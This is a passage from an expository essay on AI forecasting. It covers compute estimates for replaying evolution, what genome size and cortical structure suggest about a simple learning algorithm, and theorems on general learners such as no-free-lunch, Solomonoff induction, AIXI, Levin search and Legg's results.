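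Engineers could avoid simulating physics by letting robots evolve in the real world. But Shulman and Bostrom note that the robots would have to live and reproduce in real time, so repeating the important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

Text, mathematics and board games take little computation to simulate. If intelligence can develop in settings like these, Sempere's objection adds little to the computation required. But an engineer who relies on such settings is no longer repeating what evolution did, so evolution's success is weaker evidence that the project will work. Searching a narrower range of designs than evolution did also weakens that evidence. Ahuja and Schmidt report an objection by Jennifer Lin that evolution explored a much wider range of designs than AI researchers had by 2020, including brains whose structure changes during an animal's life. A search limited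 to familiar kinds of network could miss the necessary design, however long it runs.

Another possible omission is luck. If intelligence evolves on very few planets, one replay of Earth's history would probably fail. Hanson's median estimate is that only one planet in 10^20 produces a civilization that spreads through space. Erdil nevertheless puts the correction at no more than six orders of magnitude, because one long search is far more useful than many short ones. Under the hard-steps formula, while success is still unlikely, the chance of completing *n* hard steps grows as the *n*th power of the time available. Multiplying one world's chance of success by 10^20 therefore requires running it about 2,000 times longer if there are six steps, or about five million times longer if there are three.

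Even this is too much if some of the hard steps were the origin of life or of complex cells, which engineers can skip. Erdil argues that no correction is needed if the abilities that matter all appeared within the last ten million years, because under Hanson's model the last hard step probably came much earlier.

### What engineers could skip

Natural selection favours traits that leave more offspring, and greater intelligence often doesn't. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a better brain uses more energy and may take longer to mature. In a very dangerous environment, an animal may die before it benefits from its ability to learn. Much selection also acts on other traits, such as those involved in the contest between parasites and immune systems. An engineer could select only for performance on tests of reasoning, and could make each test slightly harder than the last.

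Evolution also searches wastefully. The same lethal mutations keep arising and killing their carriers. Selection tests mutations with similar effects separately, whereas a programmer could use results from one to predict another. A population can also get stuck at a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse even though a much better one exists further away. People can notice this and deliberately accept worse results for a while.

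Cotra adds that populations were probably far larger than the search required, since their size depends on how many animals a habitat can feed. Cutting the population by a factor of a million would cut the computation by the same factor if the search still took the same number of generations. It might take more generations, because fewer animals produce fewer useful mutations, and chance has more influence in small populations. Cotra also notes that survival is a noisy test. An animal with a slightly better brain may be eaten anyway, so a small advantage shows only over many lives. A designed test could measure the same difference much faster.

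Nobody has worked out how much these savings add up to. Shulman and Bostrom's guess of 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude covers very different situations, depending also on where the calculation starts:

| Orders of magnitude saved | What remains of Cotra's 10^41 FLOP | Cost with the chip described above | What remains of 3 × 10^51 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10^36 | 1,700 years of world energy use | 3 × 10^46 |
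| 10 | 10^31 | 6 days of world energy use | 3 × 10^41 |
| 25 | 10^16 | 10 seconds on one chip | 3 × 10^26 |

If we start from 10^41 FLOP, a saving of 25 orders of magnitude is not credible. It would leave 10^16 FLOP, which on Cotra's estimate is ten seconds of activity in one human brain, hardly enough to test a single candidate. Such a saving is plausible only if we start from the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range, where much of it could come from leaving out details of the cell that may have nothing to do with intelligence.

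Cutting Cotra's figure by ten orders of magnitude would leave 10^31 FLOP, which would take 300 million of these chips a year to perform. That is still about half a million times the 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP that Ahuja and Schmidt quote as an estimate for training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model.

### Whether 10^41 is a ceiling

Literally repeating evolution could take more than 10^41 FLOP, because that figure includes no environment, no bodies and no allowance for bad luck. Cotra suspected that it might be too low, since simulating the DNA of the simplest animals could take more computation than simulating their few neurons. She also expected engineers to improve on evolution, which would make the figure too high, and she left it unchanged partly so that the two errors would offset each other.

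She used it to answer a different question, how much training compute engineers might need with 2020 methods. She thought there was about a 10 percent chance that they would need more than the evolution anchor, and could see a case for 25 percent but not for 50. Her estimate assumes the necessary data and environments are available, so it doesn't answer Sempere.

Her best evidence is what AI systems have already learned. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. By her estimate, the world's nervous systems perform that much computation in a hundredth of a second, and would have taken about two seconds to match GPT-4's training. If engineers were only as efficient as natural selection, neither system should be able to do anything impressive. Machines also recognize objects and control movement after far less computation than evolution used to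 produce those abilities.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to evolution, because people designed both systems and GPT-4 learned from text written by people, whose intelligence took all of evolutionary history to produce. But future engineers will have the same advantages, so the comparison is still good evidence about how much computation they will need. It is weaker evidence about robust general intelligence, because a system can excel at StarCraft but be unable to learn anything else.

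If engineers can supply a suitable environment with little computation, 10^41 FLOP is a reasonable but loose upper bound on what they would need. It could be wrong by several orders of magnitude in either direction, and it gives almost no indication of how far below it the real requirement lies. Most of the errors don't matter to someone who expects the requirement to be near 10^30 FLOP. They matter much more to someone who expects advanced AI mainly because computers will eventually match evolution, since an environment that multiplied the required computation by 10^8 could delay that point by decades or put it out of reach.

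## What brains and genomes suggest about a simple learning algorithm

Evolution's search for intelligent brains may have taken the equivalent of 10^41 FLOP, but the design it produced has a fairly short description, because every person grows from a single cell whose DNA would fit on a cheap memory stick. Some researchers infer that people could work out an equivalent design themselves.

### How much a genome can hold

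The human genome has about three billion letters. There are four possible letters, so each takes two bits to record, and the whole genome holds at most 6 × 10^9 bits, or 750 megabytes. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compares this with the size of a complete wiring list for the brain. The brain has about 10^11 neurons with more than a thousand synapses each, or some 10^14 synapses in total. To record where one synapse leads, the list has to pick out one neuron among 10^11, which takes log₂(10^11), or about 37 bits. Hence:

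10^14 synapses × 37 bits per synapse = 3.7 × 10^15 bits

The list would be about 600,000 times larger than the genome, even without the strength of each connection. But a genome does have room for the wiring of a very small brain. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and a table of every possible connection between them takes about 9 × 10^4 bits, as Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) note in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, while the worm's genome can hold 2 × 10^8 bits.

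The human genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain instead of a list of its connections. Such rules can be very short. The rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size.

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes used the mismatch to argue that people learn almost everything they know after birth. He originally compared the genome with the number of synapses, but a reader objected that the number of synapses doesn't measure information, since a hundred trillion synapses in a perfectly regular grid would store nothing. Byrnes accepted the correction but thinks his conclusion holds even on very conservative assumptions.

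The 750 megabytes is only an upper limit. That is enough for a computer program of almost 20 million lines, which would not be simple. But much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, and total size is a poor guide to what a genome does. One species of lungfish has more than 40 times as much DNA as humans. The part that matters for intelligence could be far smaller, but nobody knows by how much.

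A very short description of a network may leave most of the work of finding it undone. Zador gives the example of a one-sentence rule: given the rules of Go, find the network that plays it as well as possible. Following that rule still requires searching for the network.

### The cortex and the number of neurons

The neocortex is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, which people use for tasks such as seeing, speaking and planning. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all of it works the same way. According to *The life of the cortical column*, a history of the idea, he thought the cortex consisted of columns of cells that perform the same operation on whatever input they receive. He wrote that there was "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex". His anatomical evidence was that a cylinder of cortex 30 micrometres across contained about 110 neurons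 almost wherever researchers looked.

Later work found more variation. *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex*, a 2022 paper, reports about 270 neurons in such a cylinder in the primate primary visual cortex, and concludes that recent research does not support the idea that the cortex is uniform. In macaques and marmosets, for example, one common type of neuron has small, simple input branches in the primary visual cortex and larger, more complex ones in areas further forward. Beul and Hilgetag (2015), in *Towards a “canonical” agranular cortical microcircuit*, object that the standard diagram of the repeating circuit comes from the primary visual cortex, which is perhaps the most extreme area. Most other areas have fewer cells in the same space and less distinct layers.

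Recent evidence also supports uniformity. *A ubiquitous spectrolaminar motif of local field potential power* (2024) describes a pattern of electrical activity across the layers that recurs throughout the primate cortex. *Neural architectures in the light of comparative connectomics*, a 2021 review, finds "enormous support" for a common circuit in the similarities between areas, although at the time researchers had mapped every connection only in small pieces of mouse brain. According to *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* (2026), it is still an open question whether one circuit diagram fits different species.

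The cortex probably doesn't consist of identical units. But the case for a compact algorithm requires only that one basic circuit recurs with different settings, which is much better supported. For example, *An Attempt at a Unified Theory of the Neocortical Microcircuit* (2020) suggests that a layer may be thicker in areas where it has more work to do. The paper covers only the sensory areas, however, because there is meaningful evidence that the frontal cortex computes something different.

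In a reply to a comment on the 2021 essay, Byrnes guessed that the cortex has dozens to hundreds of areas, each predicting one kind of data from another. He thought their connections and settings would take hundreds or a few thousand bits to specify, but not millions. If the areas use different learning rules, the total could be much higher. We can't tell from anatomy alone whether they do, because similar-looking circuits may do different things.

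The human brain also looks ordinary for a primate's. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues found that it has the mass expected of a primate brain with that many neurons. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (2014) adds that the ratio of neurons in the cortex to neurons elsewhere is normal too. The human brain stands out for its total number of neurons, which is higher than in any other primate.

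The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons, of which about 16 billion, or 19 percent, are in the cortex. *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024) puts the cortex's share at between 12 and 25 percent in most mammals. In *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024), the mathematician Alain Goriely argues that nobody can properly justify the figure of 86 billion, and that estimates range from 61 to 99 billion. With that much uncertainty, a moderate departure from the primate pattern could go unnoticed.

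If people are cleverer than chimpanzees mainly because they have more neurons of the same kind, our common ancestor already had the learning algorithm, and evolution only had to enlarge the brain. Writing in 2019, Zador knew of no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamentally new principle missing from a mouse's. He suggested that the step from mouse-level to human-level machine intelligence might be smaller than the step from the AI of the time to mouse level. However, counting neurons can't reveal a change in how they connect or learn.

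### Byrnes's case for a simple core

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes describes the cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts with random connections and has about 100 million repeating units. Natural selection changed this design little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet people with it invented farming, computers and rockets, which have no obvious connection to life on the African savannah. The design therefore can't be a collection of ready-made solutions to particular problems, and it is small enough to fit in a genome, so Byrnes thinks a simple core of intelligence exists. He adds that readers who doubt his account of the cortex can apply the same reasoning to the whole brain.

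In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes explains why he expects people to design such an algorithm by hand. Engineers who wanted a machine with flapping wings studied birds and aerodynamics, then built and tested prototypes, rather than breeding random machines for many generations. Researchers also wrote all the well-known learning algorithms by hand. Byrnes thinks automated search works best for programs that take little computation to run and are too complicated for a person to write. A program that recognizes trucks in photographs meets both conditions, because it runs in a fraction of a second and has to deal with countless shapes and colours. A learning algorithm meets neither, if he is right that it relies on a few simple principles.

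He also sees a problem with searching for a system that both starts with a lot of knowledge and keeps learning. Suppose each candidate has to read a biology textbook and answer questions on it. A candidate that already knows biology has less to gain from reading, so the search will tend to favour knowledge over the ability to learn. This problem didn't arise in evolution because the genome was too small to hold the knowledge. Language models are a partial counterexample, since training on text has given them many facts and some ability to learn from a prompt.

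In a comment, the writer Gwern objected that Byrnes had ignored research on evolving learning algorithms, including a search that arrived at a standard method of reinforcement learning. Byrnes replied that people had written nearly all of the resulting program, and that the search had contributed at most 104 bits. He accepted that such searches might help produce general intelligence, but doubted that they could invent an algorithm whose workings nobody understood.

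Another objection is that neuroscientists have looked for the cortex's algorithm for decades without finding it. Byrnes concedes in *Foom & Doom 1* that dozens of theories of the cortex's layers contradict one another, and that simulations based on them are unimpressive. He compares the search to the study of cause and effect in statistics, which confused people for decades until Judea Pearl and others provided a simple framework. This comparison, like his example of the Riemann hypothesis, makes it plausible that a simple idea could be discovered late, but a complicated algorithm would explain the failure so far just as well.

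Researchers may also know the algorithm already, or a close relative, without having recognized it in the brain. Artificial networks usually learn by back-propagation, which calculates how each connection contributed to an error and adjusts the connection to reduce that error. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, a 2019 review, notes that trained networks develop responses similar to those in the brain areas for vision and navigation. That suggests similar algorithms, although it was unclear how real neurons could carry out back-propagation. If the cortex learns in roughly the same way as artificial networks, it is still evidence that a compact algorithm can produce general intelligence, but not that a much better one remains to be discovered.

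### What animals inherit

Zador draws a different conclusion from the small genome. He thinks most animal behaviour comes from inherited wiring, and clever learning algorithms explain little of it. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig differently shaped burrows, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents.

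Natural selection should favour such abilities. Zador imagines two species that reach the same level of skill as adults. One has 98 percent of that skill at birth, while the other has half and needs a month to learn the rest. All else being equal, the first will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive that month and it can breed sooner. Learning is an advantage when the environment changes too fast for inherited behaviour to adapt, or when the details vary from place to place. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

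Inherited wiring can also make learning faster, because the genome supplies a framework and experience only has to fill in the details. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces the first time they see any, and then learn to recognize individuals. Young rats form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest.

This would help explain why artificial networks need so many examples. Zador mentions a system trained on more than ten million labelled questions and answers. A child who asked one question every second, day and night, would need about four months to hear that many answers. Zador thinks such a network has to extract from its data both what an animal learns and what evolution built into the animal. He suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as accurate a name for this training as "supervised learning".

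Byrnes accepts that animals inherit impressive instincts, but he doesn't count these as knowledge, which he defines as a web of concepts that a person can use to predict and plan. Zador himself calls humans an outlier, because we spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal. The instincts of spiders and colts are therefore good evidence that a genome can encode complex behaviour, but weaker evidence about how people come to understand algebra.

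### Squeezing a network through a small genome

Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested whether a small artificial genome could give a large network abilities from the start. In their method, the large network performs the task, and a smaller network acts as its genome. The smaller network takes the labels of two neurons in the large one and returns the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of neurons produces the large network's complete wiring.

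The researchers first trained the larger network briefly on its task, then trained the genome to approximate the resulting connection strengths. They then used the genome to rewire the larger network from scratch and repeated the process. They did this 500 times for a standard test on handwritten digits, then measured how well a newly wired network performed without further training. The table also includes CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories.

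| Task | Size of full network compared with genome | Accuracy before further training | Accuracy of an ordinary fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would give about 10 percent on either task. In the video game BeamRider, performance remained excellent when the genome was about 3,500 times smaller than the network. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) extended the approach to networks with internal feedback. The solutions it found performed as well as directly trained networks but were far more compressible.

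These results undermine the argument that a brain must start almost blank because the genome is small. They also show, on a small scale, how a long search can produce a small genome. The smaller genome for handwritten digits has 613 numbers, and the larger one has 1,973. To find either, the researchers showed the main network five million images (10,000 in each of 500 rounds), while ordinary training used about 1.2 million. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) similarly describes the human genome as a compressed record of ancestral experience that contains both innate expectations and the means of learning.

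The experiments differ greatly from biology. A full wiring list for the human brain is about 600,000 times larger than the genome, a far greater ratio than any Shuvaev and colleagues tested. They also copied what each network had learned into its genome, which animals can't do, and trained both networks by a method far more efficient than random mutation.

Compression sometimes produced more general solutions. A simulated cheetah trained in the ordinary way often learned to move by tumbling or by sliding on its back. With a compressed genome it ran normally, and it adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by 50 percent. But a genome trained on digits did not help with recognizing clothes, and slowed learning slightly.

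If the useful part of the human genome consists largely of such compressed results, people may be unable to derive it from theory but could still copy some of it. Zador points to convolutional networks, which apply the same small pattern detectors across an entire image, because a cat looks much the same wherever it appears. Their inventors took the idea partly from the visual cortex, so they didn't have to repeat the search by which evolution found it. Zador recommends looking for more such wiring rules in real brains. That would also be a shortcut, though it might take many separate discoveries.

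### The computation in a lifetime

Once a design exists, turning a newborn into a capable adult takes a modest amount of computation. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, then over 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, it performs:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP

This is about a twentieth of the 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP estimated for training GPT-4, and 10^17 times less than Cotra's figure for evolution. The estimate for the brain is very uncertain. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* cites a range of 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second, which would put a lifetime's computation between 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP. Even the top of that range is about half of GPT-4's training compute.

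Byrnes's estimate is among the lowest. In *Foom & Doom 1* he guesses that the right algorithm could reach human level with a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, or about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. That would take one chip running at 10^15 FLOP/s about eight months, and ten chips three or four weeks. He bases the guess on his opinions about which computations the brain performs. A commenter on the essay expects early versions of any such algorithm to be much less efficient, and therefore expects someone to get impressive results from a large cluster more than a year before a single gaming chip is enough.

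Training GPT-4 probably took more computation than a human brain does in a lifetime, but GPT-4 was much worse than an adult at learning an unfamiliar job. Unless the estimates for the brain are far too low, a shortage of computation during learning doesn't explain the difference. The brain might have a better learning algorithm, people might inherit something that GPT-4 lacked, or both.

People may still need far less data than AI systems to learn some things. If so, it is possible to build a learner that needs that little data, and its initial design can be described in at most 750 megabytes. But the advantage might come from the learning rule, from inherited expectations, or from better experience, since children can choose what to try next and have adults to teach them.

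Byrnes contrasts language models, which need examples of grammar, with the children in Nicaragua who created a new sign language without having grown up with a grammatical one. But evolution may have prepared children to learn language, so Zador could treat the same case as evidence of inherited structure. Learning to drive or program quickly is better evidence for a powerful general algorithm, because evolution can't have prepared anyone specifically for those skills. Even so, a person who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent years learning about movement and objects, and a fair comparison with a machine would have to include that experience.

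### Evolution as pretraining or as design

Whether a human lifetime is the right comparison for an AI training run depends on what evolution contributed. On one view, suggested by Amodei's reply to Patel, evolution was like the pretraining of a language model, and AI systems need more data than a child because they start without what a child inherits from evolution.

The size of the genome limits this comparison. A language model with 100 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up 200 gigabytes, about 270 times the capacity of the human genome. People therefore can't inherit nearly as much detailed knowledge as such a model contains. But they could inherit general expectations, such as that the world contains solid objects and other people, and these might save a great deal of learning.

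Byrnes instead compares evolution to the programmers. On this view, natural selection found the brain's layout and learning rule, along with the reward signals that make food pleasant and injury painful. If so, AI systems that need much more data than a person are using a worse algorithm. In his 2021 essay, Byrnes expects programmers to design the learning algorithm and write their own reward signals, starting with whatever is easy and adjusting it by trial and error.

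People who hold this view have to explain why, if the algorithm is simple, evolution took so long to produce a technological civilization. Byrnes answers that the algorithm also needs a large enough brain, suitable rewards and an environment full of ideas. Early humans gained nothing by sharing ideas unless others listened, or by listening unless others shared, whereas an AI system can start with everything people have written. If he is right, some of the delay came from these other requirements rather than from finding the algorithm.

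The two views can both be partly true, because the genome's 750 megabytes have room for a learning rule, reward signals and many useful expectations. If the brain's abilities come mainly from its learning rule, one discovery could eliminate most of the resources needed to build general intelligence. But if inherited expectations matter more, a machine with a better learning rule would still have to get equivalent expectations from data, from neuroscience or from a search of its own.

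The experiments by Shuvaev and colleagues fit the pretraining view better. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, networks wired by a genome started with a large advantage but then improved no faster than ordinary networks that had reached the same score. But the researchers chose the learning rule themselves and let the genome determine only the initial connections, so the search could not find a better rule.

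## What mathematics proves about general learning methods

Some theorems about general learning rules seem to rule out a simple and powerful learner, while others describe one in a few lines. Most of these theorems depend on easily overlooked assumptions about which possible worlds the learner has to cope with and how much computation it may use.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, are the best-known argument against a general learner. If we average over every possible problem, no learning method does better than any other, or better than guessing.

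Suppose there are *N* possible inputs, each with a right answer of 0 or 1, and a learner has seen the answers to *m* of them. There are 2^(N−m) ways to fill in the rest. If all of these are equally likely, every learner gets half of the unseen answers right on average. For example, if a learner has seen the answers to six of eight inputs, the other two could be 00, 01, 10 or 11. Guessing 00 gets two, one, one and none right in these cases, an average of one, and any other guess has the same average. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists a second version of this result for optimization, the search for the best of many candidates, which is closer to what evolution does.

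The theorems apply only if all worlds are equally likely, and nearly all of those worlds are noise. Fewer than one in 500,000 complete tables of answers can be produced by a program at least 20 bits shorter than the table. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) points out that a good model exists for any particular computable function, even though no model is best for all of them. A learner's success depends on its inductive bias, meaning the patterns it favours before it has seen any data. Convolutional networks learn from photographs easily because their bias suits natural images.

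So a shortcut has to include some assumptions about the world, but the theorems don't limit how short those assumptions can be. The theorems apply equally to human brains, which still learn a great deal.

### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a very general bias, which is that data with a short explanation are more likely than data with only long ones. His method of prediction, Solomonoff induction, considers every computer program whose output begins with the data so far. Each program gets a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, and the programs then vote on the next symbol. For a string *x* of zeros and ones, the total weight is

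M(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p), over all programs p whose output begins with x

The method predicts 1 if M(x1) is greater than M(x0), and 0 otherwise.

Predicting by a weighted vote among programs needs little data. With a suitable way of writing programs, all the weights add up to at most 1. If the shortest program for the true sequence has *K* bits, that program has a weight of 2^(−K) and is never eliminated, so the remaining weight can't fall below 2^(−K). Every wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, because the programs that voted for it held at least half. There can therefore be at most *K* mistakes. For example, a sequence that a thousand-bit program can generate will cause at most a thousand mistakes, however long it continues.

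In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, calls the method powerful, universal and highly elegant, but critically flawed because no computer can carry it out. Some programs run forever without producing another symbol, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can identify all of them. A computer therefore can't always tell which programs' predictions to count.

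Marcus Hutter's AIXI extends the idea from prediction to action. It treats every program consistent with its experience as a possible world and weights the worlds by simplicity. It then chooses the plan π with the highest value of

sum of 2^(−length of q) × (total reward from following π in world q), over all such programs q

AIXI completely defines a general agent in a few lines, but nobody can compute it. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, notes that working approximations exist, but he objects to the definition itself because a program's length depends on the machine that runs it. Legg and Hutter proposed measuring intelligence by an agent's success across all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. According to Bennett, the right choice of machine can make any software agent optimal by this measure. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective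 on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also rejects Legg and Hutter's reliance on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations.

Switching machines changes the length of every shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can be too large for a learner with limited experience. If it is a million, the limit on mistakes rises by a million. A child's inherited expectations may work like a well-chosen machine, on which the patterns of everyday life have short descriptions.

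Solomonoff induction and AIXI show that general intelligence can have a short definition if computation is unlimited. The simple core algorithm Byrnes proposes would also have to run on real computers, so these results make his idea more plausible but don't show that such an algorithm exists.

### The cost of trying every program

Leonid Levin described a general method in 1973 that computers can actually run. It works on any problem whose solutions are easy to check. The method runs all programs side by side, giving shorter ones more time, until one of them prints a correct solution. In round *k* it runs every program of length *L* up to *k* for 2^(k−L) steps. If some program of *L* bits solves the problem in *t* steps, the whole search takes roughly

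2^L × t steps

The factor 2^L doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so Levin search is as fast as the best program apart from a constant factor. But that constant is usually too large for the method to be useful. The table assumes a solving program that takes a million steps and a computer that performs 10^15 steps a second.

| Length of the solving program | Steps in the search | Time |
|---|---|---|
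| 20 bits | 10^12 | a thousandth of a second |
| 50 bits | 10^21 | 13 days |
| 70 bits | 10^27 | 37,000 years |
| 100 bits | 10^36 | 40 trillion years |

A hundred bits is only 12 or 13 characters of text. Even a search with 10^41 steps, Cotra's estimate for evolution, would only reach programs of about 116 bits. This supports Eric Baum's argument that evolution can't have relied on brute force.

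By the same formula, a researcher who correctly works out 40 bits of the program in advance makes the remaining search 2^40, or about a trillion, times faster. A fairly small insight can therefore speed up the search by many orders of magnitude. This applies only to a blind search, because a search that already builds on partial successes speeds up less.

Hirahara and Nanashima proved that an efficient version of universal induction is feasible if NP is easy on average, which roughly means that computers could quickly solve typical cases of any puzzle whose answers they can quickly check. Most computer scientists doubt this, because it would make almost all encryption insecure. Without that assumption, Hirahara and Nanashima still constructed an efficient learner that performs as well as any other efficient one. A guarantee of this kind can include a constant as large as Levin's.

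Encryption also shows why a fast learner can't be universal. A good cipher turns a short secret key into a long stream of symbols that looks random to anyone without the key. The stream has a short description and a computer can produce it quickly, so a fast learner that could predict every such stream would break the cipher. People can't predict these streams either, so human-level intelligence doesn't require that ability.

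### Legg's theorem

Legg asked whether a predictor that a computer can run could be both simple and very general. He measured the complexity of a sequence of zeros and ones, or of a predictor, by the length of the shortest program for it. He counted a predictor as learning a sequence if it eventually stopped making mistakes, however much data, time and memory that took.

He proved that any predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must itself have complexity greater than *n* − *c*, where *c* is a fixed constant. The proof is short:

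1. Take any predictor *p*. Build a sequence by asking *p* for its next prediction and always writing down the opposite.
2. The predictor is wrong about every symbol, so it never learns this sequence.
3. The program that generates the sequence consists of *p* plus a few extra instructions, so the sequence is at most *c* bits more complex than *p*.
4. If *p* learns everything up to complexity *n*, this sequence must be more complex than *n*. So *p* must be more complex than *n* − *c*.

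Legg also proved that predictors only slightly above this minimum exist. For *n* = 1,000, about 1,021 bits plus a constant is enough. But his construction has to include the number of programs of up to *n* bits that generate endless sequences, and there is no general way to calculate that number.

Legg's second theorem shows that beyond some value of *n*, which he puts at around 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system, nobody can prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences up to complexity *n*. If such a proof existed, a short program could go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one of this kind, and print the predictor it describes. The program would need only a fixed part and about log₂ *n* bits to specify *n*, so it would be a short description of the predictor. This is a contradiction, because a predictor that general has no short description. Legg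 concludes that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

This theorem doesn't rule out a simple core of intelligence, because it is about the predictor's own program before it has learned anything. A simple predictor can learn very complex patterns from data. For example, one that looks for repetition can learn a random string of a billion bits that repeats forever, because it can store the string after seeing it once. Legg proves that some simple predictors can learn sequences of any complexity, though they can't learn every sequence.

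The sequences that require a complex predictor are also practically impossible to compute, so it is hard to see why a learner would ever need to predict one. Legg describes one simple predictor that learns every sequence whose *n*th symbol, from some point on, takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute, so only sequences outside this class can require a complex predictor. But the simple predictor is no use in practice. After seeing *n* symbols, it runs all programs of up to *n* bits for 2^(n+1) steps each. After 100 symbols, a single prediction takes about 6 × 10^60 steps, which is about 10^19 times Cotra's total for evolution.

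The theorem becomes relevant again when computation is limited. Outputting the opposite of a prediction takes hardly any more time than making the prediction, so any fast predictor fails on some sequence that is almost as fast to generate. Legg notes that his result therefore holds for measures of complexity that include running time. A simple, fast learner can't learn every sequence that equally fast programs produce.

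Human intelligence doesn't meet that standard, as the example of ciphers shows. Legg's theorem is evidence against a simple algorithm that can learn anything, but Byrnes's argument only requires one that can learn roughly what people can, and the theorem sets no minimum complexity for that. The second theorem is also less of an obstacle than it sounds, because engineers regularly use learning methods without a proof of how well they will work.

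### What evolution can learn

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked what natural selection could achieve in a reasonable number of generations. In his 2009 model, an organism is a rule that responds to each set of conditions with +1 or −1, such as making a protein or not making it. For each set of conditions there is an ideal response. An organism's performance is the average of

(its response) × (the ideal response)

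over the conditions it meets. This is 1 for a perfect organism and about 0 for one that responds at random. In each generation, mutation produces a limited number of variants, and selection favours those that perform measurably better. A class of ideal rules is evolvable if this process reliably gets close to any rule in the class while the population and the number of generations stay below some fixed power of the size of the problem. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020), a survey, gives the formal definitions.

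In 2008 Vitaly Feldman proved that evolution in this model can do exactly what a restricted kind of learner can. The learner can only propose a rule and find out, to within some margin of error, how well that rule matches the right answers on average, without looking at individual examples. Computer scientists call each such test a correlational statistical query. According to *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010), the equivalence still holds if the ideal rule slowly changes.

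A learner that sees individual examples can do much better on some problems. Suppose there are 100 switches, and a lamp lights when an odd number of the switches in a secret group are on. Each example shows the positions of all the switches and whether the lamp was lit, which gives one equation about which switches are in the group. A little over 100 random examples are normally enough to identify the group by solving these equations, which takes roughly a million steps.

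Evolution can't improve its guesses gradually here, because a guess that is wrong about only one switch matches the lamp exactly half the time, no better than a guess that is wrong about fifty. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible groups of switches. Some queries test many groups at once, but if the answers are accurate only to within a thousandth, each query can rule out at most a million groups, so the search takes about 10^24 queries in the worst case.

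Engineers can use individual examples, so in principle they can solve problems that evolution can't. But their main method, gradient-based learning, may have the same weakness as evolution. A comment on *the subset parity learning problem much more than you wanted*, a post about this kind of puzzle on the forum LessWrong, says the post's message is that an algorithm for the problem exists but no gradient-based one does. If gradient-based learning, such as back-propagation, averages over many examples with limited precision, it gets much the same information as evolution does. Engineers would then need to get their advantage from other methods, or from their own reasoning about the problem.

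Feldman's result limits what evolution, the outer search, can find, but not what an evolved brain can learn, since people can solve the switch puzzle with pencil and paper. If the brain's design was evolvable in Valiant's sense, a path of measurable improvements must have led to it, and a machine could follow a similar path. But evolution on Earth may have succeeded through luck, in which case the design need not be evolvable in this sense. The model also leaves out the resources each test requires.

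### Is learning from human behaviour intractable?

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that creating human-like or human-level cognition by learning from data is computationally intractable. A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of its size, so no computer can solve large cases in practice.

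They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on human behaviour and may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Each example pairs a situation, described in up to *n* bits, with something a person might do in it. She has to find a program of at most *K* bits that does slightly better than chance:

P(the program's behaviour is one a person might show) ≥ (share of behaviours people might show) + ε(n)

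Here ε(n) may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. She doesn't have to succeed every time.

The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone provides examples of inputs with yes-or-no answers and promises that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of at most *k* bits always gives the right answer, or no program of that length does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to say which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable. The argument then goes as follows:

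1. Suppose a fast method existed for Dr. Ingenia's problem.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat its inputs as situations and its answers as behaviours, and give them to the method.
3. Run the method many times, test each resulting program on new examples, and keep the best one.
4. If that program clearly beats chance, a perfect program must exist. If not, there is almost certainly none.
5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's theorem. So no fast method exists for Dr. Ingenia's problem.

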